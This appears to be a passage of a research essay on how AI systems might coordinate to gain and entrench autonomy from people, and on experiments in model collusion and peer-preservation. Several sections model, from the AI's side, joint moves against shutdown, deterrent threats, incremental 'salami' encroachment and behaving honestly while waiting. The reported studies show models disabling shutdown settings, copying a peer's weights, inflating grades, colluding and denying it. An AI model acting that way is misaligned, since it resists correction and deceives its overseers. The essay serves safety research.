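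Moving alone could be very costly. *Making Good Choices*, an introduction to practical reasoning, compares the stag hunt to group work that succeeds only if everyone pitches in. Suppose a joint move is worth 10 to each system if all of them act, waiting is worth 4, and a system that acts without the full group gets 0 because people shut it down. If each of the others acts with probability p, independently, a system in a group of n should act only when

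10pⁿ⁻¹ > 4.

| Systems needed | Each of the others must act with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40 percent |
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent |

The matching rates that Ballestero and colleagues found give a rough idea of what focal points could achieve. Suppose nearly all the matches come from one favourite answer. Different models match 52 percent of the time, which means that each chooses the favourite about 72 percent of the time, since 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52. Copies of the same model match 72 percent of the time, so each chooses it about 85 percent of the time. If systems were equally good at choosing the same moment to act, five copies would be confident enough to move, but five different models would wait, as would ten systems of either kind. These rates come from questions where a mismatch had no consequences, so they probably overstate how well systems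 could time a dangerous move that they had never practised.

A plan that needs only some of the systems is safer for those who join, but it also gives each system a reason to leave the risk to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a voting game in which a supporter's vote changes the result only if the side would otherwise be exactly one vote short. Suppose a plan needs 13 of 25 systems, and each of the other 24 joins with probability 0.7. The chance that exactly 12 of them join, making the last system decisive, is only about 2 percent. If that system would share the gains anyway, it does better to stay out, and if all of them reason this way, nobody acts. The systems could avoid this by rewarding only those who took part, but each would then need to trust the others to keep to an arrangement that none of them had discussed.

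People can also make any signal less reliable. If systems know that people sometimes stage events to see which systems respond, each will assign a lower probability to the others acting on a real one. In a group of five, a drop from 85 to 75 percent would be enough to make every system wait. Waiting is also stable, because no system gains by moving first. A stag hunt can therefore stay peaceful for a long time even when all the players would prefer a successful joint move.

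### Repeated play

Repeated play can sustain cooperation even if the systems don't reason similarly or share a common signal. Each system only needs to expect that if it cheats now, the others will stop cooperating with it later. With the standard payoffs, a system that defects against grim trigger gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if γ, the weight of each round relative to the previous one, is at least 0.5.

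The same calculation explains tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose n identical firms share a profit of M equally in each round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of M once, after which everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. If all the firms keep the price high, each earns M/n per round, or M/(n(1 − γ)) in total. This is at least M when γ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. The German petrol stations fit this pattern, since pricing software raised margins most where there were only two sellers. Two AI systems that regularly check each other's work could likewise learn that neither gains by being strict, even if they never discuss it.

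The weight γ depends both on how much a system cares about later rounds and on the chance that there will be any. If a system values the next round at 95 percent of this one but has only an even chance of reaching it, γ is 0.475 and cooperation fails. A system that doesn't discount the future needs to expect at least two rounds, including the current one, for cooperation to hold. Many AI agents finish one task and then stop, and may never meet the same partner again.

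Agents also have to remember what happened. An agent that forgets each encounter can't punish anyone, so its partners lose nothing by cheating it. Players who can't identify each other have the same difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia says that a game repeated between anonymous players is best treated as a series of single games. Partial recognition gives something in between. If a defector's later partners find out about the defection with probability d, and otherwise cooperate as before, cooperation requires

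γ ≥ 1/(1 + d).

This is 0.5 when they always find out, about 0.67 when they find out half the time, and about 0.91 when they find out one time in ten.

An agent that runs only briefly may still be part of a player that lasts much longer. If every copy of a model wants the same state of the world, each has reason to care about the rounds that other copies will play after it stops. If partners also treat the copies as one player, cheating by one copy could hurt them all. A copy that cares only about its own task has no reason to care about later rounds.

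### Records that outlast the agents

A lasting record of each agent's behaviour can make up for short memories and changing partners. If agents can look up how a partner treated others, a defector faces punishment even from agents it has never met, and d rises towards 1. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a partner's reputation shaped reasoning models' early choices, and that the partner's actual play mattered more as the game went on.

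Agents can use a record that wasn't designed for them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a public wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. What one agent wrote there could reach others after it had stopped. Such a record can also create new focal points. Tan and colleagues explain that an option may stand out just because others have visibly chosen it before. But a record supports punishment only if it shows who did what, and people can use that information too. An independent researcher searched for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused, and found more sites where they had posted.

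Records don't always help cooperation. If systems punish any defection permanently, a single mistake leads to permanent conflict. If two systems each defect by accident in 1 percent of rounds, they have only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 50 rounds without triggering the punishment. A more forgiving strategy would handle mistakes better, but it would also punish deliberate cheating less.

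Language models can react to a longer history in ways this theory doesn't predict. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma, however much history it saw. In another dilemma, it always cooperated with no history, almost never with one round, and almost always with three. Memory makes punishment possible, but agents won't necessarily use it to support cooperation.

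Even ideal players may disagree about which kind of cooperation to maintain. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 70 percent of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first player averages 2.1 and the second 3.6, which is better for both than constant defection. But a system that expects these terms will clash with one that expects equal treatment. Duclaux and colleagues note that theorists still have to explain how players settle on one equilibrium. Shared focal points could help, and equal shares are an obvious one when the systems are alike.

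Repeated play supports small, continuing favours better than it supports a takeover. Two systems that overlook each other's mistakes every day would lose much future cooperation if either defected, whereas a takeover may leave no later rounds. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, some of the 25 models cooperated through most of a ten-round game and defected in the last round. Systems that expect their partners to do the same would need another assurance before the final move, such as bargaining power that each would keep afterwards.

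## How autonomy becomes hard to take back

AI systems that gained some autonomy by cooperating might lose it if people tried to take it back. Systems that expect this have a reason to seek entrenchment, which means making a gain in autonomy hard or impossible for others to reverse.

Usually it is enough to make reversal costly. Let L be what people lose if they leave an AI's autonomy in place, C what it costs them to end it, and q the chance that the attempt succeeds. Reversal is worthwhile when

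qL > C.

If L is 20, C is 5 and success is certain, people gain 15 by acting. If C rises to 30, they can still act, but they end up 10 worse off than if they had done nothing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. The release of dangerous AI models that can run without human help is in the first group, and society's dependence on AI is in the second.

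### Dependence

If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI systems, switching the systems off also stops the services, which can deter a shutdown even if the AI threatens no one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the people in charge may also have staked their reputations on the system, which makes them slow to admit that it needs shutting down.

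People also lose skills that they stop using. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When they worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before their centres introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterwards. A comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, but the drop came within a few months.

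Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how such losses could become a trap. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill decays at the rate βHD and grows with practice at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D),

where α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting. Because learning builds on existing skill, it almost stops when H is close to zero. Park and colleagues conclude that switching off the AI would then fail to restore skill on any practical timescale. Their equation is less pessimistic than that. If people do all the work themselves, going from no skill to half of the maximum takes only about twice as long as going from half to 90 percent. The bigger problem may be managing without the service in the meantime. In their simulations, people who did a fifth of their tasks without AI kept almost twice as much skill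 as in the baseline case.

People can become less dependent on an AI by preparing an alternative. Suppose again that L is 20 and that switching off the AI would cause disruption worth 30. A tested backup that reduced the disruption to 8 would save people 12 (20 minus 8) whenever they needed it. But if the chance of needing it is only 5 percent a year, the backup is worth 0.6 a year, and a company that has to pay 1 a year for it probably won't keep it. The company also has little reason to count the benefit to everyone else.

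Dependence gives power to the side that can better do without the other. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recounts how French forces occupied part of northern Italy in June 1945 against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off their American supplies, and they withdrew. An AI that runs essential services could have similar leverage over people because it could withhold those services, but people also have leverage over the AI as long as it needs them for electricity, chips and repairs.

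### Deterrence

An AI could also threaten to do harm if people try to end its autonomy. Suppose L is 20, reversal itself causes a loss of 5, the threatened harm is 100, and p is the probability that the AI would carry out its threat. The expected loss from reversal is then 5 + 100p, so people do better to leave the AI alone if p is above 15 percent.

A threat can therefore work even if people think it is probably a bluff, or if carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it. Schelling's example is a pedestrian who stops a truck by walking in front of it. He argues that the Western powers stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was likely enough to fight that Hungary didn't seem worth the risk, whichever side would have suffered more.

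Deterrence also favours whoever already has what is in dispute. Schelling distinguishes it from "compellence", a threat meant to make someone act. For example, a driver whose car blocks the road only has to stay there, while the other driver has to decide whether to crash. An AI must make the first move to gain autonomy, but once it has it, people must make the first move to take it away.

But the AI's threat may not be credible, because once people have begun to shut it down, retaliation might gain it nothing and ruin any chance of a settlement. Schelling's answer is to give up the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, where they would have had great difficulty retreating under fire.

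A threat that people don't believe can be worse for the AI than no threat, because it shows that the AI is hostile. Suppose the threat raises people's estimate of L from 20 to 60. They will now shut the AI down unless p is above 55 percent. If they put p at 30 percent, the threat would have protected the AI under the old estimate, but under the new one it leads them to shut the AI down.

### Small steps

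An AI that can't get away with one large gain may do better with many small ones. Suppose people lose 2 from each of ten encroachments and would lose 5 by resisting. Someone who judges each step separately would always rather lose 2 than 5, so they never resist and lose 20 in all. Schelling compares this to a child who is told to stay out of the water but starts by dipping his feet in from the bank, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim too far.

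If resisting once ends the whole series, people do better by looking ahead. They lose 5 by resisting at the first step, compared with 20 by never resisting. Resisting is still worthwhile at the eighth step, when they would otherwise lose 6 over the remaining steps, but not at the ninth, when they would lose only 4. By then the AI's gains are entrenched, although no single step was decisive. If people had to resist each step separately, they would lose 50 in total, so they would do better to give way every time.

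Announcing a threshold in advance changes the payoffs. Suppose people declare that they will resist the fourth step, and would lose 6 in credibility with other AI systems if they didn't. Giving way at the fourth step would then mean losing 8 in total, so even people who consider only that step will resist. An AI that foresees this stops after three steps, and people lose only 6. Making the steps smaller wouldn't help the AI, because the loss of credibility alone is greater than what people would lose by resisting.

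The threshold works only if everyone can tell when the AI has crossed it. *Credible Commitments* describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin in which every move has an innocent explanation, such as that troops have been sent to keep the border calm. Barnett recommends acting early with AI because people may likewise recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. Where a clear line is impossible, Schelling suggests building a reputation for occasionally reacting unexpectedly. For example, if the AI gains 2 units from each successful step and loses 10 from each one people resist, it does better to stop once people resist more than one step in six at random.

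This approach is known as salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the 1940s that he had got his rivals to slice off ever larger parts of their own party. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* describes Maass's other cases, including the contest between the United States and Spain over Florida from 1809 to 1819 and Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. China's military bases in the Spratly Islands are an example of entrenchment, because another state would now have to act more aggressively to reverse the change. But small steps can also go too far. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used these tactics in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience had a limit.

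### Legitimacy

If an AI has legal standing and contracts, taking back its autonomy can become a breach of contract. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose are meant to have this effect. Anyone who cancelled a contract with the AI might have to pay compensation, and human allies who profited from the contract would fight to keep it.

Companies are a precedent for autonomy that is hard to take back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions that companies in the United States have a right to political speech, and that the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes.

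A breach also makes later promises less credible. After Rome failed to defend Saguntum, its ally in Spain, against Hannibal, another Spanish people refused to join the Roman side. As Schelling tells it, they advised the Romans to look for allies who had never heard of Saguntum. People who broke a deal with one AI could have the same trouble with others. In the earlier coalition of three, people had to offer more than 40 to a system that fully trusted its partners but thought people had an even chance of keeping their word. If a breach halved that estimate, people would have to offer more than 80.

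However, people write the laws and can change them. An AI whose rights people could easily repeal has freedom of action but little autonomy, because it still depends on their permission. If it got those rights by deceit, few people would feel bound to respect them. Legal ownership may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

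### What several systems add and what they lose

When three interchangeable AI systems share the work, people who switch one off might lose only 2, because the other two take over. If the other two stop work in protest, the loss might be 60, because people have no rival system to turn to.

Several systems can also get around a threshold more easily. If people resist only when a single system takes a fourth step, five systems can take two steps each, and people lose 20 as before. To prevent this, people would have to count the steps of all the systems together.

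But each remaining system could gain by offering itself as the replacement. Suppose autonomy is worth 10 to each of three systems, A, B and C, and people try to remove C. If A and B both refuse to do C's work, people give up and all three keep their 10. Otherwise people remove C, and its 10 goes to A or B, or to both in equal shares if both offered. People may later remove A and B as well, and each of them faces that risk with probability d. A's payoffs are:

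| | B refuses | B offers |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 10 | 10(1 − d) |
| **A offers** | 20(1 − d) | 15(1 − d) |

A does better to offer unless B refuses and d is above 1/2. When d is above 1/2, the game is a stag hunt, and a joint refusal can hold if A and B trust each other enough. At d = 0.6, for example, each must be more than 50 percent sure that the other will refuse. When d is between 1/3 and 1/2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both offer even though both would prefer a joint refusal. When d is below 1/3, A and B are better off without C.

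People can therefore weaken the systems' solidarity by convincing A and B that they are safe. A general crackdown on AI would strengthen it by raising d. Strikes by human workers also fail more easily when employers can find replacements, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce unions' leverage.

A replacement is useful only if people will accept it. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the United States offers other governments access to an aligned AI if they agree to inspections that would stop them from running a misaligned rival. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse and start using the misaligned system because they don't want to depend on the United States.

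### The treaty in *AI 2027*

Rival AI systems might avoid undercutting each other by jointly building a successor to enforce their deal. This happens in both endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario intended as a forecast.

In the ending where misaligned American and Chinese systems take over, each persuades its country to build new weapons. Once both countries are heavily armed, the systems propose a peace treaty under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them. People believe it will want both countries to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems. By then the economy relies on AI, people know they would lose a war against it, and they have installed Consensus-1 themselves under international monitoring. Consensus-1 then waits to betray them, and they trust it more with every week that nothing goes wrong.

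In the other ending, the American system is aligned and reports the secret negotiations to the White House. Consensus-1's main purpose is to enforce a treaty dividing the resources of space between the two sides. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Once most chips are the new kind, anyone who wanted to break the treaty would first have to win a civil war.

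Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that two misaligned systems could make the first of these deals. The weaker system would have trouble telling whether the stronger one was deceiving it about the successor. Combining their goals would raise the same difficulty as the mergers Dai proposed. Gatlen guesses, based on intuition, that the American system has a 90 percent chance of needing more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. In the meantime, people might become suspicious or a more capable system might appear.

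Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler deal. Suppose a fight would give the American system a 40 percent chance of ending up in control and the Chinese system a 10 percent chance, and would otherwise destroy both. Both would do better with a lottery that gave them chances of 80 and 20 percent. But the loser would have to accept deletion, and no stronger party would exist to force it to.

The treaty with the aligned system is somewhat more plausible, because Consensus-1 has to enforce an agreed division rather than combine two sets of goals. Its designers would still have to give it that purpose reliably. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, three systems build a similar enforcer and aren't entirely confident that they have succeeded. Both treaties in *AI 2027* also require people to let AI systems design their own replacement. A government that insisted on an independent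 design could stop the plan without knowing about the conspiracy.

### Losing control without any plan

People could find it just as hard to regain control even if no AI system tried to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human work. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to workers. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and they would lose much of their influence as consumers. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens, like states that rely on oil revenue today. Machines would also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

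Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. All of this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its users asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict and resistance. Its feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas people often organise against changes they dislike, and may do so because of what they expect AI to do. This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it does less to weaken the argument about incentives, because Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public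 opinion. Resistance might also come too late, when reversal had become very difficult.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional, but to an outside observer it could look the same as a patient strategy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, which would show how much influence people had lost but not why. In *AI 2027*, a few people suspect the American system of gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, such as advice that seems to play down options against its interests.

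Evidence helps most when it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is following a strategy, and it advises a company to drop its human backup team. If 80 percent of strategic systems would give this advice, but so would 60 percent of honest ones because backups are expensive, the chance rises only to 13 percent. Suppose instead that the AI changes its advice when it believes nobody is checking. If half of strategic systems would do this but only 2 percent of honest ones, the chance rises from 10 to 74 percent. Questioning copies separately could also help. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, isolated copies of a misaligned system tell contradictory lies, which helps investigators find out what it has been hiding.

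These tests work only if a strategic system behaves differently from an honest one. If drift is already giving such a system more autonomy, its best strategy may be to do its job well and wait, which would look the same as honest behaviour. People could still limit the damage by keeping backups and practising their skills, since both make it easier to take autonomy back whether or not any AI has a plan.

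## Experiments on cooperation among language models

The theory so far leaves open how AI systems would treat each other. Researchers have looked for evidence by placing language models in invented situations where one model can protect another, or gain by siding with it, and counting how often it does so.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models for peer-preservation, in which a model, without being told to, acts to keep another model from being shut down. All eight did this, at rates of up to 99 percent. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

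In the basic design, the model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain and gets an ordinary office task. During the task, it learns that another AI agent's survival is at stake. In one scenario, the model grades the other agent's answers, which are so bad that an honest grade will lead to its shutdown. In another, the model clears a server that the company is about to retire, and one of the files contains the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt didn't mention peer-preservation.

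The model can also read a record of its past dealings with this peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later paper by the same team, describes a default version in which the record covers 47 rounds of economic games. A good peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the model and the good peer both cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds, but the model and the bad peer did so in only 2. Potter and colleagues found that models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more.

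The researchers counted four kinds of behaviour, each with its own comparison:

| What the model does | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|
| Inflates the peer's grade | The same task with no shutdown rule |
| Turns off the setting that enforces shutdown | A rate of zero |
| Spares the peer when told that nobody is watching | The same task with monitoring |
| Copies the peer's weights to another server | A rate of zero |

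Suppose a model inflates 30 of 50 grades when a low grade means its peer will be shut down, and 10 of 50 when it doesn't. Its rate of peer-preservation is the difference between 60 and 20 percent, or 40 percentage points, so grading generously in both cases doesn't count as peer-preservation. A comparison with zero instead of a baseline is weaker, because a model that would rescue any large file from a server about to be shut down also appears to be protecting its peer.

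Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. This is hard to interpret, because adding a peer also gives the model more to read and makes shutdown more prominent in the scenario. A condition with a human colleague in place of the peer would show whether the effect depends on the peer being an AI.

### AI peers and human employees

A later replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. It confirmed that models favour their peers, and in most scenarios they again favoured good peers more. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. The direction of the effect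 is therefore more reliable than any particular rate. The replication tested only the behaviours that had been statistically significant the first time, so it provides little evidence of how widespread peer-preservation is.

The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across four models, the rates for AI peers and human employees did not differ significantly. This result counts against AI solidarity, the idea that models side with other AI systems because they are AI systems. If solidarity were the main cause, models should do less for a human with the same record.

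The comparison between a model facing deletion and an employee facing dismissal doesn't rule out a modest preference for AI peers. With 50 runs in each condition and rates near 50 percent, a gap must reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The stakes also differ, since a dismissed employee can still find another job. If models consider deletion much worse than dismissal, equal rates could even mean that they care more about the human.

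Equal treatment in separate cases also doesn't show whether a model would side with an AI against a person, as a coalition against people would require. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes an experiment that tests this more directly. The model has to clear a server, and the only other server has room for either the peer's weights or a file that a human partner needs, such as research data or visa documents. The peer and the human both have trust scores of 9.5, so a model that consistently saved the peer would be favoring an AI over a person it had equal reason to trust. However, it might just be preventing the greater loss, since the human would lose a file while the peer would lose everything.

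The motive may matter less for human oversight. If a company uses one model to decide whether another should keep running, leniency is a problem whether it comes from loyalty to AI systems or from reluctance to get anyone dismissed. The motive matters more for predicting a takeover, because a model that protects people and AI systems alike has no obvious reason to help AI systems take power from people.

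### Collusion in markets

Models may also collude because they benefit from it, even without loyalty to one another. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer demonstrated collusive pricing by language models. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* mentions their work and later examples, including sellers that coordinated in auctions. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) describes experiments in which competing agents divided up a market without being instructed to or openly coordinating. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its competitors in Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which models run vending-machine businesses.

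These results fit the theory of tacit collusion and show that models can find a profitable joint strategy without help. But a model that raises prices may be doing what its owner wants at the customers' expense, so pricing experiments are better evidence of what models will do for profit than of whether they would side with each other against the people they work for.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

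*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether models will accept an advantage they know is unfair. Four models play a game against each other, and one is offered either a private message channel or secret hints to share with a partner of its choice. The model is told that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. It can refuse without penalty, and the tool works only if the chosen partner also agrees.

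Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight larger ones. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer.

Many of the proposed alliances never formed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but 97 percent of the time it chose to partner with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused, so only 3 percent of its alliances went ahead. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake 95 percent of the time. Each offer was independent, so the models couldn't learn from earlier refusals. A coalition would have the same difficulty if its members couldn't tell who was willing to join.

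Several variations help explain why models accept:

- **No instruction to win.** Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and the scoring. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, though it still accepted every private channel. DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24 percent for hints and 68 percent for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and all the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, behaved much as before.
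- **Neutral wording.** When the offer still described the tool as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 58 and 90 percent of the time.
- **An ethical warning.** When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, none of the larger models accepted more than 16 percent of the time. Three of the four small ones still accepted more than half the time.
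- **Fair tools for everyone.** Qwen2.5-72B accepted every tool that was openly available to all players, so its earlier refusals probably did reflect concern about fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused these tools too, which makes its refusals harder to interpret.

The results for neutral wording are worrying because anyone who wanted models to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair. But they are weaker evidence of bad intent, because private alliances are normal in many games, and a player who isn't told that an alliance is unfair may see nothing wrong with accepting it.

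Newer models show the same sensitivity to wording. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the tools to four of them for the card game *Liar's Bar*, 50 times for each combination in this table:

| | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
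| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 accepted the channel and refused the hints every time, although the offer described both as unfair. A general attitude for or against collusion wouldn't produce that pattern.

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted unfair hints 68 percent of the time when told that an outside evaluator couldn't inspect its decision, and 36 percent when told that the evaluator could. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every hint once the offer mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see the decision. This suggests that it was reacting more to signs of a test than to the risk of getting caught.

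Zeng and Rudzicz later asked models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases the model said no, almost always after being told that the observer could see only the model's report. The two OpenAI models denied accepting collusive tools but never fair ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, and Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool. A penalty of 10 points for having accepted didn't consistently make denials more common, which is another reason to doubt that leniency programmes would work well on current models.

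Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models keep playing to see what happens after acceptance. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. Allies with a private channel challenged 31 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in games without one, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74 percent of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. No one enforced these promises, but the allies had up to 30 more games in which to retaliate, so repeated play may have helped sustain cooperation. The experiment used only three random seeds and models much weaker than the best available in 2026.

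### A private channel in a cooperative team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members were supposed to work together rather than compete, on tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling hospital patients or arranging meetings. They gave two agents in each team a secret channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. In the first version, the instructions didn't suggest that the pair should favour each other, while a second version told the pair to maximise their joint reward. The main comparison covered 19 models, with ten random seeds and two runs per seed.

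Nakamura and colleagues measured how close each agent came to the best result it could have achieved given what the others did. A pair gains an advantage if it comes closer than the rest of the team. GPT-5.4 also rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| | Pair's advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
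| Secret channel and instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues call the behaviour in the first row unprompted collusion. The count is weak evidence for it, because at least 11 of 19 models would gain advantage about 32 percent of the time if the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall. At least 15 would gain advantage only about 1 percent of the time, so the evidence that the instruction had an effect is much stronger.

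The advantage may also have an innocent explanation, since a secret channel gives two agents more opportunity to talk. In one message from the condition without the instruction, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. It would help to add a control team in which two agents have an extra channel that everyone can read.

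Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose ordinary actions, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Reading only the messages would overstate collusion in these cases and miss it in others, such as when a pair gains an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

When Nakamura and colleagues told agents to pursue hidden goals, success depended on who was in the pair. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their goals more reliably than pairs of agents from ordinary departments. This fits what the coalition models imply about complementary abilities. The researchers also found that auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion.

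### Rival explanations

It is unclear why models protect their peers. A second article in Fortune (2026) suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation even when a model resists its own shutdown, because the model may recognise that the shutdown would also harm a peer. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre behind the peer-preservation study, says that the term "peer-preservation" only describes what the models did and doesn't imply consciousness or genuine intent.

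Most of the possible explanations make different predictions, so a suitable experiment can separate them:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Less protection in a realistic setting | Use real software and real company names |
| Imitation of human loyalty | More protection for good colleagues, human or AI | Vary the colleague's record |
| General reluctance to harm | Protection even for bad colleagues, human or AI | Replace the AI with a human |
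| Caution about company property | Equal care for other valuable files | Replace the weights with a database |
| AI solidarity | AI peers come before equally trusted people | Make the model choose between them |
| Task incentives | Less cooperation when it doesn't help the task | Remove the instruction to win |
| Strategy | More help for peers that can return it | Vary whether the two will meet again |

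*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes several of these tests. In one, the company says it no longer needs a file, which contains either the peer's weights or customer transactions. If the model saved only the weights, its behavior would be hard to explain as ordinary caution about data. Another test pairs a model with a peer from a different developer. If a Gemini model protects Claude as readily as it protects another Gemini, a special bond between copies can't be the reason.

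Role-play is hard to rule out as an explanation, because a fictional company and a trust score of 9.5 could lead a model to treat the task as a story about friendship. The same team therefore also ran the server tasks in software that developers use, 100 times per scenario with each of two models. In 16 runs, the model noticed that the supposed weights file consisted almost entirely of zeros, yet the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. This is some evidence against pure role-play, though a model could notice an odd file without concluding that the whole situation was fake. Even if a model were only playing a loyal colleague, it could do just as much damage by behaving the same way in real work.

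Misunderstanding looks less likely, at least for Kimi K2.5. In the replication, a language model classified the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before saving its peer's weights. In 99 percent of cases, Kimi K2.5 had recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead anyway. The reasons a model writes may not be what caused its choice, but they show that it had registered the instruction.

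Together, reluctance to harm and imitation of human loyalty best fit the peer-preservation results. Reluctance to harm can explain why models protect bad peers and human employees. It would also explain why Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes considered the shutdown unethical and openly refused the task. Loyalty can explain why models protect peers with a good record more. Neither explanation requires the models to have a shared interest as AI systems.

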